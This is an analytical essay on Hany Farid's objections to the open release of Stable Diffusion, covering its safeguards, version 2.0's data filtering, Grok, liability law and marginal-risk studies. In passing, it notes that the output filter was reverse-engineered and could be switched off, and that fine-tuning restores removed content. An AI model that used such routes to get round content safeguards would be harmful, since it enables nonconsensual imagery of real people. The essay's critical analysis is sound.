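# Hany Farid's criticism of openly releasing image-generation models such as Stable Diffusion

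## Hany Farid and the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, which produces pictures from written descriptions. On 22 August 2022 its developers published it for anyone to download, run and alter. The company most closely associated with the release was Stability AI, a start-up founded by Emad Mostaque. Within weeks, Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how to tell real images from fake ones, objected that the model had been released without guardrails to stop it producing certain kinds of content. Farid (2024) repeated the criticism to a US Senate committee in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*.

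Farid received a doctorate in computer science in 1997, taught at Dartmouth College from 1999 to 2019, and now holds a joint post at Berkeley in electrical engineering and computer science and in the School of Information. He is one of the founders of digital image forensics, the study of the traces that editing or synthesis leaves in a picture. He was also on the Microsoft team that built PhotoDNA, which reduces a photograph to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so that websites can block pictures investigators have already catalogued. A newly generated image is not in the catalogue, which is one reason image generators matter to someone with his background.

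Farid also has a stake in this debate. Maiberg (2026), in *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)*, introduces him as a cofounder of GetReal, a company that specialises in detecting AI-generated images, and demand for its service presumably grows with the supply of convincing fakes. He advises the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes C2PA, a technical standard for recording where an image came from, and he has recommended that standard in interviews and to the Senate. He also sits on the board of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns against nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. In KQED's *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'*, a radio interview from September 2022, he admitted to "a biased worldview" that comes from seeing more of the downside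 than the upside. He does not oppose the technology itself, and told the Senate that he uses generative AI in his own work almost every day.

### How the model works, and what a download hands over

A text-to-image model learns from pictures paired with captions. Farid explained in a December 2022 essay for The Conversation that training corrupts each picture step by step until only visual noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the corruption. After hundreds of millions of repetitions, the network can turn pure noise into a coherent picture for nearly any caption. Researchers call these systems diffusion models.

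Stable Diffusion works on a compressed copy of the picture. According to figures in the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group where the model originated, an encoder shrinks a 512-by-512 colour image (about 786,000 numbers) to a 64-by-64 grid with four values at each point (about 16,000 numbers). Training adds noise to the small grid. A network of 860 million parameters then predicts that noise using the caption, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

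When someone uses the finished model, the network makes two predictions at each step, one from the user's prompt and one from an empty prompt. The program exaggerates the difference between them:

noise estimate = N(empty) + *s* × (N(prompt) − N(empty))

Here N is the network's prediction and *s* controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. The sample program that the researchers published with CompVis' *Stable Diffusion* sets *s* to 7.5 and runs the process for 50 steps. A decoder then expands the grid into a full-size image.

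The weights are the learned numbers inside these networks, and anyone who has them can run the model. Producing them took 256 data-centre graphics processors and, by the developers' estimate, 150,000 hours of computing, but copying them costs almost nothing. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described a single file that "compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes" and put the memory needed to run it at 6.9 gigabytes, which a good home graphics card can provide. Farid told KQED that his laboratory had a copy running in about an hour.

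In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, whereas a hosted model stays on its owner's computers and answers requests through a website or app. The owner of a hosted model sees every request. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations, that human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those, and that OpenAI had deactivated the accounts. These are the company's own figures, and they exclude violations its detection system missed. OpenAI had also improved its text filters for all users at once. A developer who has published weights can do none of this, because it doesn't receive the prompts, has no accounts to close, and can improve filters only for people who choose to install them.

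Under CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for Stable Diffusion, the developers reserve the right to restrict "remotely or otherwise" any use that breaks the terms. But they have no remote way to restrict a copy of the model on a private computer, and the same licence makes the copyright permission irrevocable.

### Three release decisions

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), published in May, described Google's model, Imagen, and explained why its researchers would release neither the code nor a public demonstration. Their reasons included harassment and misinformation, but they gave at least as much space to the training data. Part of it came from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The researchers' own early tests suggested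 that Imagen favoured lighter skin tones and matched professions to Western gender stereotypes. They promised to look for a way to release models while weighing the value of outside auditing against the risks of unrestricted access. Farid told KQED that Google refused him access even for forensic analysis.

OpenAI expanded access to DALL·E 2 gradually and did not publish its weights. For its predecessor, *GLIDE* (2021), the company had withheld the main model, which had 3.5 billion parameters, but in December 2021 it published the weights of a smaller model trained on filtered data. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), access to DALL·E 2 began with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. In May OpenAI began adding up to 1,000 people a week. In July, when Michigan Public (2022) still described the testers as a vetted group of mostly researchers, academics,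 journalists and artists, OpenAI announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people from the waitlist. It dropped the waitlist in September, by which time more than 1.5 million users were making over two million images a day.

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the company removed the most explicit images from the system's training data, rejected prompts and uploads that its filters caught, took steps to prevent photorealistic faces of real people, and monitored use with both software and staff. Farid, an early tester, considered these safeguards thoughtful but "not perfect".

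Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in stages over about two weeks. In the second week of August, it gave the model to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). A copy leaked before the public release, and ActuIA reported that users of the forum 4chan were soon making nude images with it. Stability AI made the code and weights public on 22 August (Open Future, *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license*, 2022). Stability AI (2023) later described its aim as making foundational AI technology "accessible to all".

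Farid attributes the decision to Stability AI, which is fair as shorthand, since the company announced the release and its founder defended it, but other groups also helped create the model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* credits the first version to a team led by Robin Rombach, by then at Stability AI, and Patrick Esser of the video start-up Runway, both from the CompVis group at LMU Munich. The weights appeared on CompVis's page at Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download. Runway released version 1.5 on its own page. When someone raised an intellectual-property complaint there, the reply, preserved in Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*, included thanks to Stability AI for a "compute donation". It is not obvious that any one of these parties could have kept the model private.

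### What safeguards the first version had

Farid wrote in The Conversation that Stability AI had chosen a full release "with no guardrails on what can be synthesized", and he spoke to KQED of "zero guardrails" and "no rules". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the developers supplied an output filter, a watermark and a licence with restrictions on use. However, none of these could stop a user who wanted to get around them.

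The filter came with the standard software package and was on by default. A contributor uploaded the filter's files to CompVis's page on 20 August, two days before the public release (CompVis, 2022). It acted only after the model had finished an image. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, text proposed for the model's documentation, natolambert explained that the filter compared the image with a fixed list of "not safe for work" (NSFW) concepts, each with a hand-set threshold, and that the developers hid the list to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that it targeted sexual content but ignored violence and gore. They complained that the poor documentation made it hard for well-meaning developers to improve the filter.

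Stability AI never presented the filter as binding. Its release announcement described the filter as removing outputs that "may not be desired by the model user" and said users could readily adjust the settings. A filter that users control can help them avoid coming across nudity by accident, but it does very little to stop someone who is looking for it. That autumn, The Decoder wrote that people could pay to use Stable Diffusion online with content filters, or download it free and run it without content restrictions.

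CompVis's sample program also added an invisible watermark to each picture to help viewers identify it as machine-made. The watermark might help trace a fake afterwards, but it does not prevent someone from making one.

CompVis did set rules in the licence. It attached eleven restrictions, which anyone who passed the model on, altered or not, had to pass on too. Users may not break the law with the model, exploit or harm minors "in any way", harass or defame people, or spread false information to harm someone, and they are accountable for what they generate. No clause names sexual images of adults, so a victim of NCII would have to rely on the general terms about harassment and unlawful use. The right to enforce those terms belongs to the licensor, who cannot know what a private user has made.

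The model card, which describes the model's proper use, was stricter than the licence. Rombach and Esser wrote in the card that the model was for research only, that impersonating people without their consent was misuse, and that the training collection contained adult material, which made the model unfit for products "without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". Their list of misuses, copied from the card of another model, DALL·E Mini, included sexual content "without consent of the people who might see it". That phrase refers to the consent of viewers rather than of the people pictured, and the list reads as though nobody had thought hard about NCII. The research-only condition is also difficult to reconcile with a licence that permits commercial use, or with an announcement that invited "developers, creatives, and just anyone" to join in.

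The model card lists filters on the training images for size, estimated aesthetic quality and watermarks, but none for sexual content. The developers also supplied no technical barrier to pictures of named people, which OpenAI had worked to prevent, so Farid's description is accurate on that point. He overstates the case on sexual content, because a default filter existed and a casual user would have encountered it. Confusion in the first days would have been understandable, since Hugging Face added the explanation of the filter to the model's page only on 30 August, according to the page's change history (Hugging Face (2022)). That does not excuse the same wording in his 2024 testimony. He could defensibly claim that Stable Diffusion had no guardrail that users couldn't disable.

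### Version 2.0

Stability AI released version 2.0 in late November 2022, and this time it built a safeguard into the model's weights by using an automated filter to remove adult content from the training images. A model trained on few images of nudity is bad at generating them, so this kind of safeguard remains in place whatever software people use to run the downloaded model.

Mostaque removed NSFW material from the new version because of the danger of combining it with images of children. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes his message to users, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." By his account, the model kept images of children, but Farid writes slightly differently in The Conversation that the new version could no longer depict either NSFW content or children, because some users had created child abuse images.

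Celebrities and the styles of particular artists also became harder to produce. This change did the most to hinder fake pictures of famous people, but Mostaque denied having removed them on purpose. The new version used a different text encoder, the component that interprets the prompt. He said that the old one, from OpenAI, was trained on data with "loads of celebrities and artists", while the replacement was not. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to suspect that avoiding lawsuits was also a motive.

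Many users were angry. Some accused the company of censorship, and one group announced plans to raise money for a model without restrictions, arguing that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Mostaque answered that users could restore what they missed by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of images. He said adding content to a model is much easier than taking it out. He meant to reassure his customers, but his answer also showed the limits of filtering training data, since people who download the model can add back what the company removed.

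The filter also made the model worse for ordinary users. It removed many harmless photographs along with the explicit ones. Stability AI conceded in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so the model drew people badly, though it drew buildings and landscapes well. Version 2.1, released on 7 December, used a looser setting that still removed adult content but mistakenly removed fewer harmless photographs.

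Meanwhile, the output filter seems to have received less attention. One developer who wanted it for a picture-posting bot wrote in a fast.ai forum thread, *Stable Diffusion v2*, that it appeared to be off by default in the new version and that no documentation explained how to restore it. This is a single user's report, but it is consistent with the company's shift from checking outputs to cleaning data.

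None of this affected the copies of version 1 already in circulation. Their owners had an irrevocable licence and no reason to upgrade if they preferred what the old model could do. CompVis's page for the earliest version 1 file has since shown about 69,000 downloads in one month.

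## Farid's case against releasing image models without safeguards

In 2020, before Stable Diffusion existed, Farid told Knowable Magazine that fake content was nothing new and that the threat was "the democratization of Hollywood-style technology". He said anyone could now make a photorealistic fake without skill or effort and spread it on social media. Stability AI then gave him a clear example of this threat. His later examples include a hosted service, so it is unclear whether he objects to open release itself or only to missing safeguards.

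### From synthetic faces to Grok

In February 2022, six months before the release of Stable Diffusion, Farid and Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University published experiments in PNAS using faces generated by StyleGAN2, an earlier kind of image generator. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports that 315 participants sorted faces into real and synthetic with 48% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. Another 219 people received training and feedback but reached only 59%. A further 223 people rated faces for trustworthiness and scored the synthetic ones 7.7% higher on average.

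Nightingale and Farid recommended building robust watermarks into image generators. They also asked their field to reconsider its "often-laissez-faire approach" to releasing code that anyone could put into any application. Their experiments support the first recommendation better than the second. If people can't recognise a fake by sight, a hidden mark would help, but the experiments did not measure how much misuse comes from publishing code.

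By September 2022 Farid was criticising a specific release. He told KQED that of the three companies' policies "it's the lowest common denominator that matters", and that the lowest was now "no rules". He also said he was "not 100% convinced that we should have done this stuff", referring to synthetic media in general, not DALL·E in particular. He developed these remarks into an argument in a December essay for The Conversation, and has reused much of it since. In *This Month in Generative AI*, a column for the Content Authenticity Initiative, Farid (2024) added that wider access "does not distinguish between the good, the bad, and the ugly".

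In September 2024 Farid spoke on stage in Berkeley, in a conversation later released as The Edge's *Deepfakes with Hany Farid*. By then his main target was Elon Musk rather than Stability AI. Farid said that Musk had "unleashed" Grok, a chatbot, and also Flux, "an image generator without guardrails". He was wrong about Flux, which Musk's company xAI obtained through a partnership with a start-up called Black Forest Labs, as Fortune (2024) reported. The Decoder traced that start-up to former Stability AI developers who had worked on Stable Diffusion. Farid didn't mention that some of the same people had therefore helped build the image models in both of his main examples.

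Two months later Farid gave the Senate an updated version of his 2022 essay. He had originally written that Stability AI made its rivals' caution "largely irrelevant", but now blamed both Stability AI and Grok. He also set out his fullest list of remedies. *Mitigating the harms of manipulated media* (Farid, 2025) kept the testimony's call for "reasonable and proportional interventions" that would leave room for creative uses. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, online by early April 2026, he was putting most of his hope in lawsuits.

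### How the argument works

Farid argues that the least careful developer determines what images everyone can make. Google can withhold its model and OpenAI can screen every prompt, but someone who wants a picture that most companies forbid needs only one capable model without such limits. Society is therefore, in his words, "at the mercy of the lowest common denominator". As evidence, he pointed out that OpenAI relaxed its rules on recognisable people shortly after Stable Diffusion came out, but he did not show that the release caused the change.

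This reasoning is convincing about determined abusers but much less so about the total amount of abuse, because plenty of people will try whatever is already on their phone and give up if it blocks the request. Careful companies can still prevent that casual abuse, so "largely irrelevant" seems too strong a description of their overall effect. If one unguarded release is enough to undermine everyone else's safeguards, it is also hard to see why anyone should object to the next one, a complication Farid doesn't discuss. He could answer that the models keep improving, and that a better unguarded model can do harm that earlier ones could not. He told his Berkeley audience, for example, that Flux seemed to have solved the old problem of drawing hands.

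Farid also argues that developers could have seen the misuse coming. He cites pix2pix, open-source software developed by researchers at his own university, Berkeley. It changes an image's appearance, for instance by turning a daytime scene into a night-time one. Someone used it to create DeepNude, which turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Farid told the Senate that the creators of pix2pix "could and should have foreseen this weaponization", and he repeated the charge in The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes*.

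This criticism is harsh on the pix2pix researchers. They published their work in November 2016, a year before the Reddit user who gave deepfakes their name began posting, and DeepNude appeared only in June 2019. Farid's phrase "shortly after its release" understates that gap of more than two and a half years. But the same dates strengthen his case against Stability AI. When it released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, sexual deepfakes had been circulating for almost five years and the model's own card listed impersonation without consent as a misuse, so nobody involved could plausibly have been surprised.

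Farid also argues that nobody can take back a released model. "The cat is out of the bag," he told KQED. He also told KQED that the pictures themselves stay online even if a victim wins some redress years later. A company that publishes weights therefore has to do its safety work beforehand.

Farid concludes that developers must "build mitigation strategies before predictable harms occur". For academic work, he wants peer reviewers to consider ethical and safety concerns before publication, and he wants universities to require more ethics, history and philosophy of engineering students. He also thinks researchers should sometimes ask whether to create a technology at all, but he offers no test for when they should ask, which leaves the most demanding part of his position vague.

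His own laboratory follows a version of the rule. He said in Berkeley that it spends about a third of its time making fakes, which it needs for research on detection, and that it does not release them. He is also cautious about publishing detectors. Some image generators are trained to fool a detector, so a good detector could help someone train a better generator.

### The exchange with Mostaque

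When people raised concerns about abuse, Emad Mostaque replied that "ultimately, it's peoples' responsibility" whether they use the technology ethically, morally and legally. Farid quoted this reply without comment in 2022, but in 2024 he told the Senate that it was, depending on your viewpoint, "spectacularly naive, cynical, or simply indifferent".

With those words, Farid accuses Mostaque but doesn't refute him; the reply has to come from Farid's other statements. Farid agrees that users are to blame, but he rejects the idea that a user's guilt excuses everyone else. He told Scientific American that there is "blame up and down the stack", starting with the person at the keyboard and including the maker of the product, the companies that host it and the social media companies that let the results spread. He wants the rule that applies to physical products, under which a manufacturer can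 be liable for harm that it "knew or should have known" its product would do.

Mostaque's position works in practice only if somebody can find the users. The developer can't trace people who use a downloaded model, so holding only the user responsible will often mean that nobody answers for the harm. Farid has the stronger argument here, although he has not established how much of the blame belongs to the developer.

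### The virus analogy

Stability AI said that its open approach took powerful technology away from the few and gave it to the many. Farid responded in The Conversation by comparing this to publishing the formula for a deadly airborne virus that anyone could make from kitchen ingredients. He suspected that few people would celebrate a researcher who did so, even if the researcher argued that such information should be widely available.

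The comparison to publishing the formula for a deadly virus works against the claim that wide access is good in itself. It also captures how easy copying is and how permanent publication is. But it is a poor guide to the size of the danger. A virus spreads without further human help, whereas someone has to make every abusive picture and usually needs a website to circulate it, so there are later points at which to intervene. Most people who make pictures with a computer also want something harmless, while the formula for a deadly virus has few innocent uses.

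Farid saw at least part of this. He wrote straight afterwards that image synthesis does not "pose the same direct threat", and argued instead that it erodes trust, with effects on elections, public health and climate policy. This was an odd choice, because non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is a more direct harm that injures an identifiable person, and he could have argued from it without the virus comparison. He told the Senate that making NCII once took thousands of pictures of the victim and now takes one, so the danger has spread from film stars to anyone with a photograph online.

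### Openness or missing safeguards?

Farid told the Senate that Grok had "followed a similar course" to Stable Diffusion. He was referring to its lack of limits, since Grok is a hosted service and xAI had not given users an image model to run on their own computers. His examples were images of Kamala Harris embracing Donald Trump and Mickey Mouse with an assault rifle, along with material he called more offensive and dangerous.

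xAI could restrict Grok after releasing it, but Stability AI could not do the same with downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion. In January 2026, after criticism that people were using Grok to victimise women and children, xAI announced that it was blocking sexualised edits of real people for every user on X, the social network where Grok operates. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the change covered paying subscribers too.

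Farid makes two complaints and tends not to separate them. The first is that a company launched an image generator without adequate limits, which applies to both Grok and Stable Diffusion. The second is that the company gave up its ability to correct the mistake, which applies to Stable Diffusion but not Grok. He objects mainly to the missing safeguards, and open release makes the problem worse because a release cannot be undone.

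Farid does not oppose openness itself. He told the Senate that open-source releases are "of great benefit to the larger research community" and that developers should weigh this benefit against the risks. He had seen the drawbacks of secrecy when Google refused to give him access. But he has not explained how to weigh the benefit against the risks. It isn't clear whether he would accept the release of a model trained without any sexual images, or a release only to vetted researchers.

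His advice to developers does not settle this either, because most of it suits hosted services. He told the Senate that they should:

- attach C2PA labels to everything they generate, with a hidden watermark and a digital fingerprint in case someone strips the label out
- use a language model to catch requests for NCII, CSAM and other illegal content, and a second check on the finished picture
- verify who their customers are, as banks do, so that users know they are not anonymous and investigators can trace them

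A company that publishes weights can include the first two in its software, but users can remove them. It also has no customers to identify when people run the model on their own computers. These measures would have helped a lot with Grok but very little with Stable Diffusion, the model that prompted Farid's criticism. For models released like Stable Diffusion, he relies on restraint before release and, for "the remaining bad actors", on legislation and lawsuits.

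### OpenAI's share of the blame

Farid has usually presented OpenAI as the careful company. He called its safeguards thoughtful in 2022, and in Berkeley in 2024 he said firms like OpenAI were not "setting out to burn the place to the ground". He has criticised it on other grounds, especially for training on copyrighted work without permission.

In the autumn of 2022, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew disagreed with this division between careful and careless companies in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They accepted that OpenAI's precautions had worked on its own product, and knew of no clear case in which anyone had made DALL·E 2 produce particularly offensive content. But they objected that OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible and published many details of how it worked, so others could raise money for copies with fewer protections. OpenAI's long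 report on the risks barely mentioned this possibility, though other developers had already copied its language model GPT-3. Stable Diffusion was openly released less than five months after DALL·E 2, and the three held the companies behind both models responsible.

The three researchers concluded that first developers are the best targets for pressure, since there are few of them and inventing something is harder than copying it. They thought that image generators that could be abused were probably inevitable, but that a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers time to prepare. This is a useful addition to Farid's argument because the timing of a release could matter a great deal even if someone was always going to release such a model.

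However, the word "copycat" is unfair to the Munich group behind Stable Diffusion, which published its method in December 2021, four months before OpenAI presented DALL·E 2. OpenAI's success may well still have encouraged investors and users, and according to the post, Stability AI acknowledged DALL·E 2 as a principal inspiration.

The post still shows an inconsistency in Farid's position. He blames the pix2pix researchers for what a stranger built with their work, and by that standard OpenAI owes some explanation for what others built after DALL·E 2. He could reply that working code helps an abuser far more than a scientific paper does, and that OpenAI took precautions while the pix2pix team took none that he knows of. Those differences would reduce OpenAI's share of the blame but not remove it.

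OpenAI's later conduct has not helped Farid's case. In September 2025 it launched Sora 2, an app that makes realistic videos from written prompts, and deepfakes quickly flooded social media, according to WBUR (2025), which had Farid on as a guest that December. A company that is cautious one year evidently may not be three years later, which is a reason to prefer enforceable rules to praise for good companies.

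### Lawsuits and pressure on intermediaries

Farid now prioritises legal liability. "The laws aren't going to do it," he told Scientific American when asked what would protect people fastest. He wants victims to be able to sue a company if its product caused harm that it knew or should have known about. The threat of damages would give developers a reason to consider safety before launch. A court would also have to examine whether the company could have foreseen the harm, which is the central issue in his complaint about Stable Diffusion.

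In the United States, the usual obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In 2024 Farid asked Congress to modernise it. In the later interview he argued that it "most likely" doesn't protect generative AI, because the company's own product, not a third party, creates the content.

That reading is most plausible for a chatbot or a "nudify" app, where the company's computers produce the picture. When someone downloads the weights, their own computer produces it, and the developer would argue that it supplied a general tool that somebody else misused. A site that hosts models uploaded by its users has a better claim to Section 230, since those models are fairly ordinary third-party content. Farid's theory is therefore weakest for open releases. A plaintiff would also have to decide whom to sue,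 because many groups contributed to Stable Diffusion.

His other strategy is to pressure the businesses that abusive services depend on. He named the "couple dozen companies" that host the material, the Apple and Google app stores, and payment firms such as Visa, MasterCard and PayPal. He had told the Senate that financial companies changed the behaviour of Pornhub and Backpage, a classified-advertising site involved in sex trafficking, by withdrawing their services. He called asking internet infrastructure companies to drop customers "more fraught". Payment firms can hurt a business that sells access to a free model, but they have no power over someone who runs one at home for private use.

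Farid has become more pessimistic about removing images after they appear. In 2024 he proposed that social media companies share a database of known NCII to stop people from re-uploading the same images. In the Scientific American interview he still supported such matching for CSAM, where the same files circulate for years, but he doubted that it could keep up with generated NCII. A site might block one image, he said, and "I can make 100 more in the next 30 seconds."

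This explains much of his hostility to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the American law against NCII. He worked on early versions of it with the law professors Mary Anne Franks and Danielle Citron, and says it was "a pretty good law when it started" and "a terrible law on the way out". He objects that it does not hold the makers of nudify apps accountable and that victims still have to find the images and report them. Platforms then have 48 hours to act, but he thinks the damage happens in the first 90 seconds. He also expects people to abuse the reporting system, because the law has no penalty for false reports. Other critics share this last concern more than the rest. The Commonwealth Club (2025) summarised their objection as a concern that the law's vague wording could justify censorship.

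President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. It made it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated images of real people, and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. Farid calls bills of this kind "completely ineffective", which goes too far, since he complained in 2024 that no federal law covered such images. He is right that the act targets the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them. It places no duties on a developer that releases an image model without safeguards.

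## The case for releasing image models openly

Around the time of the release, Emad Mostaque told the columnist Parmy Olson that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not control image models. In her column, which the Taipei Times carried in August 2022, he said he was more concerned with public access to AI than with the harm his software could cause.

OpenAI, for example, stopped DALL·E 2 from drawing politically sensitive subjects, though no voter or court had asked for that rule. The banned subjects included Ukraine, which Russia had invaded six months earlier. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, while people who hold the weights can set other limits for their own purposes.

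Olson was uneasy about calling this democratic, because democracy depends on governance and she saw little oversight of Stable Diffusion. Mostaque answered that several thousand developers and supporters had discussed on Discord, a chat service, when the model would be safe to release. But those people had chosen to join the company's community, and nobody consulted the people whose photographs others might misuse, so Stability AI was about as self-appointed as the companies it criticised.

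Mostaque also expected 99% of users to have good intentions. Even if he was right, the other 1% could be a lot of people, since 1% of DALL·E 2's users that September would have been more than 15,000. He added that fake images were coming anyway and that people would learn to assume any picture might be generated. This argument addresses political disinformation better than NCII, because a fake nude can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

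### What other people could build

In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a statement to a House subcommittee in May 2023, Stability AI argued mainly that open models would widen access. It said they would help people who lacked the training or money to make art, and that developers could build new applications on them. Stability AI (2023) made its arguments about competition and transparency in a separate submission to the Senate that month. It said that small firms could build rival services without training a model from scratch, and that hospitals, banks and law firms could adapt a model without showing confidential data to a supplier.

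AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng had made a similar case in *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI* a few weeks after the release, though he did not discuss misuse. He was excited that other developers were building Stable Diffusion into their own drawing tools, and he hoped that generated pictures could help train other systems, such as self-driving cars.

Some of these benefits don't require open weights. Ng wrote that DALL·E could also help him draw pandas for his daughter. The tools that outsiders built are better evidence for openness. On his blog, TechnoLlama, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz reported dozens of applications within weeks, including a Photoshop plug-in and a program that improves rough sketches. By February 2024, according to Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), more than 1,400 outside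 developers had published about 2,000 variants of SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, though the count doesn't separate useful variants from abusive ones. One research team had used SDXL to reconstruct what a person was seeing from as little as an hour of brain scans.

The company also cited, as a sign of success, an estimate that Stable Diffusion models produced up to 80% of all AI-generated images. If the estimate is even roughly right, a great deal depended on the safeguards in that one family of models.

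### Inspection and repair

Open weights also allow people outside the company to check a model. Stability AI told the Senate that researchers could "look under the hood", whereas the public may have to trust what the developer of a closed model says about it. Because Rando and colleagues could take Stable Diffusion's filter apart, they were able to discover that it ignored violence. Farid's own experience also supports the argument, since Google refused him access to Imagen even for forensic work.

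Kapoor and colleagues add two reasons scientists may need the weights. Companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents anyone from repeating experiments on them, and their safety measures can block legitimate research, such as simulating how people behave online, including toxic behaviour. But the weights are often not enough. To trace a bias to its source, researchers also need the training data, which developers of open models often don't release. Outside auditors were able to find child abuse images in LAION-5B, the collection behind Stable Diffusion, because the collection was public.

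None of this shows that everyone needs the weights. A developer could give them only to vetted researchers, as Stability AI did at first. But a company that does its own vetting can turn away critics like Farid. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, which would meet most of the scientific need without a public download.

The argument that open release lets outsiders repair a model is weaker, because fine-tuning creates a safer copy and leaves the original unchanged for anyone who prefers it.

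### How much risk a release adds

Critics of open models sometimes warn about things that people could already do. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask how much risk a release adds to what closed models and older technology already made possible. They call this the marginal risk. If it is small, withholding the weights would prevent little harm. They adapted their method from computer security, and it has six steps, which they worked through for digitally altered NCII:

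1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who would misuse the model and how. With NCII, the culprits are usually individuals or online groups who target public figures or people they know.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People had long used Photoshop to fake intimate pictures, and by 2020 an automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
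3. **Describe the existing defences.** Older software of this kind already ran on ordinary computers, so controlling it was unlikely to work. Social media companies could still remove the images, and a nonprofit, Stop NCII, coordinated removals across platforms.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the result, people without expertise can use it. The developer of a closed model can enforce guardrails, but users of an open model can easily get around them. The researchers also cited several real cases of harm.
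5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Cracking down on models tailored to NCII, and on the images themselves, is feasible.
6. **State the uncertainties.** Better safeguards on future models won't stop people misusing the old ones, and abusers can move to anonymous or encrypted services.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models "pose considerable marginal risk at present" for NCII and that plausible defences "seem hard". They applied the same steps to software that finds security flaws, but judged the added risk there to be low. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse, and only the one on CSAM completed every step.

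This result strongly supports Farid's criticism, partly because the paper's 25 authors included people at Hugging Face, Meta, GitHub and the Open Source Initiative, all of which have an interest in openness. Anyone who uses marginal risk to argue that fears about open models lack evidence has to make an exception for sexual imagery.

The paper supports Farid less on remedies, since it favors action against the tailored models and the images rather than the general model. But it was written in early 2024, when people had had Stable Diffusion on their computers for eighteen months. Its advice on handling a model that was already widely distributed does not justify the decision to release it.

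The answer also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. In August 2022 few people outside research had a comparable model at home, so Stable Diffusion added a lot to what people could do. A similar model released today would add much less, because the old ones are still available. Every later developer can use that excuse, even if many small improvements eventually make the abuse much worse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm will follow, partly because users can later fine-tune away a model's protections.

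Like Farid, Kapoor and colleagues offer no way to weigh the risk of releasing a model against the benefits, and they acknowledge that their method therefore can't be used to decide whether to release it.

### US policy since 2024

In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* (July 2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights "at this time". It wanted the government to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. This advice is weak support for open image models because NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) formally covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters. The agency knew of no open image model with more than 10 billion, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 is far smaller.

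When NTIA looked at the smaller models anyway, it agreed with Farid. It found that open models increased the risk of CSAM and NCII compared with both closed models and older technology, because they let people make so many images so fast. It also pointed out that a closed model had produced the fake intimate images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, so keeping the weights private doesn't always prevent such images.

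The Trump administration has been friendlier to openness. Its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, said that the choice between an open and a closed release was "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government should create a "supportive environment" for open models. But Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House had left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

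In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. Two months later the White House described its testing framework to leading AI companies, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the voluntary tests apply to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, although a breakthrough open model might later have to undergo review. An open image generator would be exempt both because it is open and because it has no hacking abilities.

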